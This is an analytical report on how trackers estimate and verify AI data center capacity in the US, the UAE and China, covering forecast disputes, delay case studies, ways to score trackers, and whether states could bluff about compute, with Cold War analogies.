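News reports mentioned cancellation anyway. On the day the estimate came out, *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that about a third of the year's data centers would be late or might never be built. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data for an article about the United States, where about 12 GW was due. According to Latitude Media, most of the 5 GW under construction was in the US, so that figure appears in both the world and US versions. TechSpot then credited Sightline with an estimate that 30–50% of the AI data centers planned for the US that year would be "delayed or canceled". KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026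 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) gave only the top of that range.

By October, the headline also omitted the year. Action News Jax's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), with content from the rigging company ProLift, describes nearly half of "all planned projects" as delayed or canceled. Half of everything on Sightline's list would be 95 GW, far more than the 5–8 GW that Sightline had suggested might open late.

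A tracker who relied on the later headlines would make a lasting error in the capacity count. A campus that opens a year late doesn't belong in the 2026 count but does belong in the 2028 count, while a canceled campus belongs in neither.

### The reply from SemiAnalysis

Knuhtsen and colleagues, replying for SemiAnalysis in June 2026, objected mainly that Sightline's list was incomplete. The list's scope supports this objection, since it covers sites larger than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024 (Sightline Climate, 2026). Large data centers take years to develop, so the list probably omits many of the sites opening in 2026 because developers announced them before 2024. It does include newcomers who promised to build within a year or two, and they are the most likely to be late.

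The investment bank Jefferies also found far more construction than Sightline did. WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that Jefferies counted 24 GW planned in the United States for 2026, of which 12 GW was under construction by June. The share not yet started seems similar to Sightline's, but the 12 GW under construction was more than twice Sightline's 5 GW. Jefferies attributed part of the apparent shortfall to duplicate counting.

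SemiAnalysis's other main argument is that its own forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. This argument is weaker, because a forecast can be both stable and wrong. SemiAnalysis also says it "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. But it said so in June, before the outcome was known, and 1.7 GW was CoreWeave's own target, so the claim shows only that two forecasts agreed.

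There was stronger evidence that cancellations were having little effect. At least 12 states had bills to pause data center construction by April 2026, but mostly in places where little was planned. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and developers planned less than 5 MW there. This argument is weaker now, because in August the governor of Texas paused new data center connections in one of the country's biggest markets.

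Sightline doesn't seem to have replied in public. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on an outlook from a firm called Currence that gave the same figures as Sightline's February count, with 777 projects, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. Five months of building should have changed the last figure, so the outlook looks like a repeat of Sightline's count, and a tracker shouldn't treat it as an independent estimate.

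### How much opened in 2026

The year isn't over, so nobody has a final figure. The most useful partial figure comes from SynMax, which watches construction sites by satellite and sells the results.

In January 2026, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* predicted that the year would fall at least 4 GW short of a target of 22.6 GW. By the summer, SynMax had published a more specific forecast, *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*. Both SemiAnalysis and Industrial Info Resources (IIR), which supplies SynMax's project list, had forecast the 21 GW in the title. SynMax noted that developers hadn't cleared land for about 2 GW of it, and that projects totaling several more gigawatts would have to open earlier than similar projects usually do.

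SynMax added that 21 GW would be possible only if it was missing projects, and that it saw no evidence of this. But its own test of an earlier list, in SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, gives good reason to worry about missing projects. On September 8, 2025, IIR listed 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, as due to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time. Yet about 10 GW opened in all, because another 5.3 GW came from projects that were not on the list in September. (The parts add up to 10.8 GW, so SynMax must have rounded or counted something differently.)

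Accepting every date on the September list would have overestimated the total capacity opened by only 10%, even though the dates were wrong for about half of the listed capacity. Cutting the list by half would have produced a forecast of 5.5 GW, little more than half of what opened. Site checks that identified exactly which listed projects would be late would have produced the same forecast, unless they also found unlisted sites. Crews must already have been working at many of those sites, since large data centers rarely go from bare ground to opening in ten months.

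The same test implies a construction pace of roughly 1 GW a month (10 GW in just under ten months), or 6 GW in the first half of 2026 if the openings were evenly spread. Reaching SynMax's forecast would then take another 8–10 GW in the second half, and reaching the 21 GW forecast would take another 15 GW. SynMax's range is therefore more plausible, although developers would have to speed up to reach even 14 GW.

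SynMax has been less consistent about why it expects 2026 to disappoint. In the summer, it said the bottleneck was getting projects to the start of construction. By September, in *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is*, it said its 2026 forecast was lower than other people's because of limits on advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors to memory. A shortage of chips can leave finished buildings empty, but it doesn't prevent construction from starting.

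The published totals also measure different things. S&P Global's 451 Research put US grid power for data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025, up 25% in a year. Goldman Sachs puts US data center demand in the same year at 31 GW, less than half as much, and that difference is far too large to be a measurement error.

| Source | Capacity or demand added | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Nearly 6 GW in 2025 | Large data centers worldwide |
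| 451 Research | About 13 GW in 2025 | Grid power for US data centers, including crypto mining |
| Goldman Sachs | 10 GW in 2026 (forecast) | Power demand of US data centers |
| SynMax | 14–16 GW in 2026 (forecast) | Facility power at new US data centers |
| SemiAnalysis | 21 GW in 2026 (forecast) | Probably IT power |

The forecasts in the last two rows may be further apart than they look. SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live* says its megawatts are total facility power, while SemiAnalysis usually counts IT capacity. If SemiAnalysis's 21 GW is IT power, it equals about 25 GW of facility power, assuming facilities draw 1.2 times their IT power, and the gap between the two forecasts is 9–11 GW instead of 5–7 GW.

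Forecasts of the total can also be too low. In June 2025, 451 Research expected data centers to need 58 GW by the end of the year, which was 6.4 GW less than it later counted and included only about half of the year's growth. BloombergNEF notes that most public forecasts of US capacity have risen in the past year. Developers were still missing their dates, but a tracker who lowered the forecast total for that reason alone would have made it less accurate.

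### What gave three late projects away

An accurate national total is little help to someone interested in a particular site. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three projects that were real but late, and the evidence that revealed each delay.

The first is a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, the developer, DataOne, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It had never built a data center in the United States, and it hoped to finish the first phase in four months with prefabricated parts. It admitted a delay in June. Late equipment deliveries added two months, and installing the equipment then took much longer than putting up the shell. In September, the building still lacked half of its chillers. At the end of the year, about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW was running.

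The first 25 MW was about three months late, and the later phases slipped further. SemiAnalysis estimates that all of the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, four or five months late. The second 50 MW was still unfinished in late June, almost six months after its deadline, when SynMax flew a thermal camera over the site. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* describes a first building running at partial load, with about 25 of the 62 generators on, and a second, which IIR had listed as opening in February, still under construction. Even so, SemiAnalysis considers 10 or 11 months a fast time for completing a first phase.

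Core Scientific, which builds data centers for CoreWeave, gave early warnings in its financial reports. In late 2024, it planned to begin delivering capacity by the middle of 2025. In its next quarterly update, it mentioned permitting problems at Denton, Texas, and changes to Nvidia's chip design, and promised 250 MW across its CoreWeave sites by the end of the year. In a mid-2025 filing, it attributed further delays to weather and construction. The satellite image showing that chillers were missing at Denton dates from October 29, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its earnings. The warning was right, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't say how much of the 250 MW arrived on time.

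Permit files showed signs of a delay at Oracle's Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico. The public schedule called for construction to start in late 2025 and the campus to be operating by the end of 2026. In December 2025, state regulators found that both planned power plants could exceed the pollution limits the developer had requested. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, the regulators ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision from April 22 to July 21. SemiAnalysis told its clients that month to expect a delay.

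The contract for the gas pipeline was based on it being in service by August 15, 2026. The state refused to let it cross public land, and then in April federal regulators' staff objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't approved the route. The developers missed the 30-day deadline to fix this, which led to the full federal review and SemiAnalysis's new date of 2029. On June 10, Oracle still told investors that its customer would get capacity in the first half of 2027.

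| Project | Promise | Evidence of delay | Warning before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Vineland | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | Chillers for only 25 MW, September 2025 | 3 months |
| Core Scientific, Denton and other sites | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Buildings without chillers, October 2025 | 2 months |
| Oracle, Project Jupiter | Operating by the end of 2026 | Letters from state regulators, December 2025 | 12 months |

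Missing chillers are convincing evidence, but they give only a few months' notice. That is enough for an investor waiting for an earnings report but almost useless to a utility planning a transmission line. Permit files gave a year's notice at Project Jupiter, where images of busy construction crews would have suggested that the project was on track.

SemiAnalysis chose these three cases itself, and all of them favor its forecasts. It doesn't describe any site that it expected to be late but that opened on time. The Project Jupiter case is also unresolved. Oracle plans to deliver capacity there by the middle of 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects it to miss that date.

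### How to score a tracker

A fair score needs a list saved on a known date, with a capacity and an opening date for each site. The easiest measure to calculate is the realization rate:

*Realization rate = listed capacity operating by the date ÷ listed capacity due by the date*

For IIR's September 2025 list, this is 5.5 ÷ 11, or 50%. It measures how reliable the listed dates were, but doesn't count anything missing from the list.

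An error in megawatts can include the missing sites, and there are two ways to calculate it:

*Net error = forecast total − actual total*

*Site error = listed capacity that did not open + unlisted capacity that did*

By SynMax's figures, the September list had a net error of about 1 GW and a site error of 10.8 GW. A company selling transformers to the whole market cares about the net error, but a treaty monitor cares about the site error because it is looking for particular buildings.

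The error in months is the actual opening date minus the forecast date, weighted by capacity so that a gigawatt campus counts more than a 30 MW building. Leaving out projects that still haven't opened makes the tracker look more accurate than it is, because it removes the longest delays from the average. It is better to include each one with its delay so far as a minimum. Vineland's second 50 MW was at least six months late by July 2026, and that figure should rise every month until it opens.

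Cancellations need a separate score because the delay of a project that never opens can't be measured in months. They are also hard to observe because developers rarely announce them, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that even hyperscalers quietly drop sites. Nobody has officially canceled Data City, the 5 GW campus in Texas with no sign of construction, so a tracker who waits for an announcement will keep listing it as delayed. Scorers should therefore set a rule in advance, such as treating a project as abandoned after two years without activity. If work resumes, they can record a false cancellation.

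Scorers also have to agree on when a data center opened. IIR lists the first two buildings at Abilene as opening on July 31, 2025, but their developer, Crusoe, gave September 30, according to SynMax. At the Helios campus, SynMax found a building running in July 2026 that IIR still listed as opening on November 30. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that its first Fairwater data center in Wisconsin was fully operational, but two months later, thermal images in SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* suggested that part of it was at partial load or still ramping up. The definition of "opened" can change a tracker's score by several months.

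A tracker should predict delays better than a simple guess. SynMax reports that among projects with listed dates earlier than its median forecast, 69% of the capacity was late. That is a modest improvement on guessing that every project would be late, which would have been right for 50% of the capacity on the whole list. SynMax did much better with the most unrealistic dates. Of the 12 projects with listed dates earlier than SynMax thought possible, 11 were late, and the exception was a 30 MW site.

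### Who publishes enough to be scored

Epoch AI is the easiest tracker for an outsider to score, because it publishes dated forecasts for named sites and explains its reasoning. In late 2025, for example, it predicted that xAI's Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders can also see its mistakes, such as the April estimate for Abilene that it had to halve. Because new estimates replace old ones on its pages, scorers would be wise to save copies.

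SynMax publishes its overall results, but only clients can look up the 168 projects behind them. It also chose the test after the outcomes were known. Its advance forecasts are a harder test, and the one from September 2025 seems to have been too optimistic. In that forecast, *Beyond the Hype* predicted that about 22% of the capacity due in 2025 and 2026 would be late, but half of the capacity due by the following June missed its date. The periods differ, so the comparison is imperfect.

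SynMax has made other forecasts that it could now score. For the region served by the grid operator PJM, its *PJM 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* forecast that 2.2 GW of the 5.6 GW due by August 2026 would be late. For Texas, its *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* projected that 3.1 GW of 4.7 GW would be late, although about half of the Texas total was for crypto mining.

One of SynMax's forecasts about named sites should be settled soon. In April 2026, SynMax thought that one building at Stargate's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, might be delivered by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The developers had promised the campus for the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Oracle both replied that construction was on schedule.

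SemiAnalysis and Sightline are harder to score. SemiAnalysis publishes selected successes and the size of its revisions, but keeps its forecasts for most sites behind a paywall. Sightline's forecast for 2026 is public, but outsiders can't check it without the list of 140 projects. If Sightline adds new projects to the list and reports what share of the new total opened, it won't have tested the forecast it made in February.

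The firms that grade their own forecasts also have a commercial interest in them. Sightline used its delay estimate to launch a weekly newsletter. SynMax warns investors that delays will cost companies over $3 billion in earnings by the end of 2027, and sells a subscription that shows which sites are late. SemiAnalysis benefits if people believe that free estimates are worthless and careful paid ones are accurate. Each firm therefore has a reason to publicize its best calls and say little about the rest, though these interests don't all bias the forecasts in the same direction.

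## Projects in the Gulf and China, where public records are thin

Almost all the sites on which the trackers have been tested so far are in the United States, where an outsider can often read the air permit, the county's approval and the utility's plans. People who track compute disagree about how well site checks work without those records. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they show little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists describes their argument and agrees that no satellite can photograph a chip indoors, but replies that images can still show whether a company has built what it claims.

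### Ajman and Colossus

The federation tried this in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where Khazna was building a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Its study compared Khazna's announcements with eight free images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

| What Khazna announced | What the images show |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: it had broken ground | October 14, 2024: a marked perimeter and disturbed soil, so the claim was true |
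| October 2024: the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: the steel frame was still unfinished |
| April 21, 2025: the "steel structures" were complete | April 3, 2025: large parts of the foundations were missing |
| April 2025: the initial phase would be complete in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: the roof was well advanced, so the date was realistic |

The federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something unusual by "steel structures". If the company meant the metal frame, the announcement came about four months early. A tracker with only the press releases would have had no reason to doubt the announcement.

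In 2024, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. An estimate of the site's own generation based on the permit would have missed more than half of the turbines. The federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation. xAI began removing turbines after the public complained, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that regulators had by then approved permanently.

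Public records still made the Memphis images much easier to interpret. The local utility had labeled one planned substation as 150 MW on a satellite picture of the site. When another of about the same size appeared, analysts could guess that it would also supply 150 MW, and the utility's plans matched that guess. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, and the published capacity was 300 MW. Without the published figure, a tracker would have had only the range.

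Outside observers have less evidence to work with in Ajman. Substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors, where satellite images can't show them. Chartering a plane to count turbines is also much harder in the Gulf than in Tennessee.

### Five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi

The UAE's largest project, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, began as an agreement between governments. The presidents of the United States and the UAE attended its unveiling in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles and was breaking ground on the first gigawatt (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Trackers can now record the project as 5 GW or zero, depending on whether they count announced or built capacity.

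| Status | Capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW | Government press release, May 2025 |
| Allowed to receive US chips | No capacity stated | G42 has needed no license since July 2026 |
| Under construction, according to the developers | 1 GW | First phase, called Stargate UAE |
| Visibly under construction | About 200 MW | Two partly built structures, November 2025 |
| Confirmed as running | 0 | Epoch AI's entry of November 23, 2026 |

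Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the first land clearing to June 9, 2025, three and a half weeks after the ceremony. Its latest sharp image, from November 2025, shows two buildings and no clear evidence of more. A tracker that listed the whole first phase as under construction at that time would have overstated the visible work by a factor of five. G42 may well have started other buildings since then.

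In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year* (2026) reported that the first 200 MW phase was expected to start operating before the end of the year. Epoch AI's timeline lists both buildings as operating on December 1, but that entry is a forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI's staff judged that the buildings were three to six months behind Ajman but going up faster. Ajman is now due in December 2026, more than a year late. A tracker who recorded the December 1 entry as fact would be relying on a year-old photograph and a comparison with a delayed project.

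Export licenses used to set a rough upper limit on computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements suggested that G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each had 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, that would be 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings. Filling the whole first phase, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 million H100-equivalents, would have taken eight years at that rate, or somewhat less with newer chips. But in July 2026 the United States dropped the license requirement for G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The change removes an obstacle to construction, but it also means trackers can no longer use licenses to limit their estimates.

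War has made the rest of the project harder to follow. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials will probably keep the first phase where it is but spread the other 4 GW across the country. They are considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

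If officials do scatter the project, a tracker watching the original 10 square miles could wrongly conclude that they had canceled most of it. The new sites would also be difficult to find, because Data Center Map, the public directory that published *Stargate UAE*, now shows addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East only to paying clients. Electricity may be the best remaining check on the total. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the project at full capacity could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A country can't easily add that much supply without anyone noticing.

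### What Huawei has running at Horinger

Some sites in China have the opposite problem from Abu Dhabi, because much has been built but outsiders don't know what is inside. Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models, and one unconfirmed report suggested that the campus could grow to 50 buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to estimate what was there.

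The images show three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, the roofs have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye think those buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with a total IT power of 286 MW as estimated by Epoch AI's cooling method.

Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation in satellite images by August 2026. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the cooling fans have colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. For the fourth building, the best evidence was a public record, a local government announcement that it had completed an acceptance filing in late September. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites this announcement and allows three more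 months for installing servers.

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the three working buildings at 170 MW, assuming that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger area. The rate in AI buildings may be higher or lower. If every rack were in use, the total would be about 224 MW.

Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to estimate that 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were running, assuming four months between sale and use. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. The total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

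Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Their range for Horinger is wide, but even its top is less than a tenth of the roughly 1,475,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Data centers* now gives for Colossus 2. They also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

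A tracker who relied on the report of 50 buildings, and assumed they matched the average capacity of the four AI buildings, would have estimated 3.6 GW, or 21 times the capacity that was running.

### Unbuilt and idle data centers in China

A data center can be finished and still do little computing, as may be the case in Horinger's North zone, where the roofs look empty. Unbuilt and unused capacity need different corrections. A tracker should leave unbuilt data centers out of the current stock but include idle chips that are already installed, since the owner could probably start using them within days. A finished building without chips has no computing capacity, but its owner has already done most of the slow work.

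Satellite images usually show whether a site is bare land or a finished building. They are much less useful for distinguishing a building full of idle chips from one with no chips, because the fans may not be running in either. In the North zone, one of the two buildings that Cottier and Bye show has no visible cooling equipment, and nothing had changed there for at least six months. It could be an empty shell or house ordinary servers that need little cooling.

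China's planning system gives local officials reasons to announce and build data centers before they have customers. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist, argues that the country has overbuilt computing capacity and underuses it. According to the article, a national plan for 2021–2023 called for the number of server racks to grow by 20% a year. The plan also set a utilization goal, but a local government can install racks much more easily than it can find companies to use them. Another national program, Eastern Data, Western Computing, encourages construction in western provinces where energy is plentiful, often far from the customers.

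China's official totals don't separate used capacity from unused. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts the total at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, about the peak speed of 1,000 H100s, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 exaflops, but in 32-bit arithmetic. Chips are slower at 32-bit arithmetic, so the two figures don't show whether China met the target.

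Tom's Hardware's *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* reports a ministry's statement that China has built 42 clusters of 10,000 AI chips, with a total capacity of more than 1,590 exaflops. If both numbers described the same 420,000 chips, each chip would be almost four times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and five times as fast as Huawei's 910C. More likely, some clusters are much larger than 10,000 chips, or the total includes data centers outside the 42 clusters.

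An estimate can also start from how much computing companies use, but idle chips then become the main source of error. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing that Chinese companies appear to need for training and running their models, and gets a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Including chips that are in reserve, in transit or waiting between jobs raises the total to 2.8 million if 20% of the fleet is working at a time, or 1.4 million if 40% is, and nobody outside China can observe the actual rate.

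Some planned capacity may never get chips. *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths* (Global Times, August 2026) reported that the energy company Envision had completed China's largest AI computing park, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and put it into operation. The article gives a planned total of 2 GW but no figure for how much was running. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 2 GW of IT power would need about 950,000 H100-equivalents. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March add up to only about 690,000 H100-equivalents. The park could have used other chips, but it is hard to believe that anything close to 2 GW was running. The park is also not one of the two sites that Cottier and Bye thought likely to match Horinger, although they may have missed it.

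The AI company DeepSeek is planning a cluster with less computing power than its chip count suggests. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data center it is building. Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger implies that each chip is worth about half an H100, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly Horinger's current capacity. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

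Developers who plan to use American chips depend on export decisions in Washington. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A finished building intended for those chips could become one of the world's largest AI data centers or stay almost empty, and satellite images taken before the decision would not show which.

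Chips approved for export may not have been delivered or installed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that American officials approved licenses for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". If each were about as powerful as an H100, they would add almost three-quarters to the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates China had obtained legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Counting licenses as deliveries would be much the same mistake as counting Envision's 2 GW as running.

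### 775 projects in one total

Researchers who cover many countries rarely have time to inspect each site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* used news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024 to record 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. That total combines existing and planned projects, which is reasonable for a study of who runs data centers. It would be a badly misleading measure of capacity, because a campus with no foundations is counted at its full announced cost.

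The researchers found reports of setbacks, including delays, cancellations and trouble finding customers, for 12% of the projects overall, 14% of those in China and 36% of those in Russia. The true rates are probably higher, because a developer can abandon a project without telling anyone, and few failures are reported in countries with little press coverage. Sightline Climate found that 26% of the large projects due in 2025 alone were late.

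The study describes its dataset as a sample and warns that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, which leaves gaps, especially in China. It found no named operator for 53% of the projects, which make up 36% of the total value, partly because planned data centers often haven't announced one. American companies operate 48% of the total value, and their share would be 84% if they also operated all the unattributed projects.

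The dataset appears to have a very large gap for China. Projects operated by Chinese companies make up only 5% of its total value, and almost none of the value of projects described as being for AI. Yet Epoch AI's estimates from customs records imply that China accounts for over a third of the compute added outside the United States since 2022. The two studies measure different things over different years, but that probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. The dataset therefore seems to omit many existing projects as well as include unbuilt ones.

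### Working without permits

Outside the United States, public evidence is thinnest for the stage between a project's press release and the clearing of its site. Epoch AI's entries show how much of this evidence a tracker has to work without.

| Evidence | Abilene | Abu Dhabi | Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official filings | Hundreds of pages of permits | None among the main sources | A local government notice |
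| Latest sharp image | Several in the past year | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| Cooling equipment | Identified | Unknown | Counted on the roofs |
| Signs of operation | Parked cars and substation load | None yet | Moving fans, vapor and parked cars |
| Chips | Oracle's delivery figures | Estimated from expected supply | Inferred from Huawei's sales |

The lack of public filings mainly makes trackers slower to detect delays. Permit files gave a year's warning at Oracle's New Mexico campus, but trackers have nothing similar for projects in Abu Dhabi or Inner Mongolia and will usually learn that one is late only when the building is visibly unfinished.

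The loss of precision is smaller for data centers that are already running. Expressed as a 90% interval, Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power would be a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The range for Horinger's compute corresponds to a factor of about 2. Some of that extra width comes from not knowing which chips the site uses, which would also be a problem at an American site with a secretive owner.

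Estimates are much less certain for national totals and planned construction than for a single working site. ChinaTalk's highest figure for China's total compute is five times its lowest. In Abu Dhabi, the planned 5 GW is 25 times the 200 MW that satellite images have shown under construction. A new high-resolution image of the site would show whether G42 has started the other eight buildings that Epoch AI expects in the first phase, but not where the remaining 4 GW will go.

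## Whether a state could use false or abandoned projects to mislead

The missing 4 GW in Abu Dhabi and the quiet buildings in Horinger's North zone probably have ordinary explanations. But a government that wanted to mislead a rival about its computing capacity might leave much the same evidence. It could exaggerate its capacity by promoting data centers it doesn't expect to build, or conceal working capacity at sites that outsiders have written off.

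There is no well-documented case of a government hiding a working AI data center or announcing one as a bluff, so the argument relies on analogy, mostly with nuclear weapons. The closest evidence is that some governments reportedly understate their computing projects and that smugglers have brought many chips into China, but neither shows that a state has hidden a working data center. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because successful concealment would leave no public record. A bluff is also hard to recognize, because a campus that a government never meant to build looks just like one that ran out of money.

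### Why a state might exaggerate, and why it might not

A government might hope to discourage a rival. If the rival's leaders think they have already lost a race to build AI, they may spend less on it or settle for an agreement.

The gain from exaggerating capacity is clearer in negotiations over limits. Suppose a state has 20 GW of AI data centers but convinces its rival that it has 30 GW. If the two agree to cut capacity by a quarter, the state's limit would be 22.5 GW, and it could keep building. This works only if the rival accepts the starting figure without checking it.

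A government may also want chip makers, cloud companies and engineers to treat its country as a major market, much as a developer announces a campus to attract tenants.

The main reason not to exaggerate is that the rival may respond by building more. A state that depends on imported chips also risks having its supplier tighten export controls to limit capacity that doesn't exist. Exaggeration therefore suits a state whose rival is likely to give up. The Soviet Union exaggerated its military strength in the 1950s, but the United States was richer and responded by building more.

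### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, the Soviet air force showed off its new long-range bomber, the Bison, at an air show in Moscow. By the usual account, ten Bisons flew past the stands, circled out of sight, and came back with eight more. Foreign observers counted 28 aircraft instead of 18.

The trick added only ten bombers to the count. The rest of the overestimate came from American forecasters, who assumed that Soviet factories would keep building bombers at a high rate. By 1956 they were projecting that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1960, and it built only around 100 Bisons in all.

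The missile gap followed the same pattern. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A US National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians have since estimated that the only operational base had as few as four.

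Khrushchev gained little from the boast. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba partly because Soviet weakness had been exposed.

American analysts have also overestimated rivals that were not trying to look strong. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999, the agency projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's later count for that year.

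| What American officials forecast | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers in 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 or 1962 | 500 | 10–25 launchers in 1961, perhaps fewer |
| Chinese nuclear warheads in 2020 | Over 460 | Low 200s |

Analysts sometimes overestimated an adversary without being deceived, so an inflated forecast is poor evidence of deliberate deception. *China's Silos* (Cameron, 2021) gives another Cold War example. In the 1970s, US analysts expected Soviet missiles to be accurate enough by the early 1980s to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Later research in Soviet records suggests that the missiles didn't become that accurate until the end of the Cold War.

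Forecasts also aren't always too high. In 2021, the Pentagon projected that China could have 700 warheads by 2027, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it had about 620 by mid-2026. An analyst who dismissed that projection because of the missile gap would have been wrong.

Photographs ended both Soviet bluffs. American spy planes began flying over Soviet bases in July 1956, and satellites followed in 1960. Observers could check a bluff about data centers from the start, because anyone can buy images of a site in the Gulf or Inner Mongolia. This makes it hard for a state to exaggerate the capacity it has already built. Capacity promised for 2030 is easier to exaggerate because nobody can photograph it yet.

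### What a convincing bluff would cost

A claim is persuasive if a weak state would find it hard to make. Any government can promise 5 GW of data centers, so a rival learns almost nothing from the promise about which states can build them. A finished building is better evidence, because a state without money or electricity would struggle to put one up.

The costs given earlier for American projects provide a rough price list for bluffing.

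| What the rival sees | Rough cost per gigawatt | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement | Almost nothing | Everything |
| Empty shells | $2–3 billion | Power, cooling and chips |
| Buildings with power and cooling | $9–11 billion | Chips |
| A working AI campus | $30–38 billion | Who uses it, and for what |

A fake campus convincing enough to pass a careful site check would cost about a third as much as a real one. The state could then make it real by installing chips, so a rival would be right to worry about the site even if it knew the buildings were empty.

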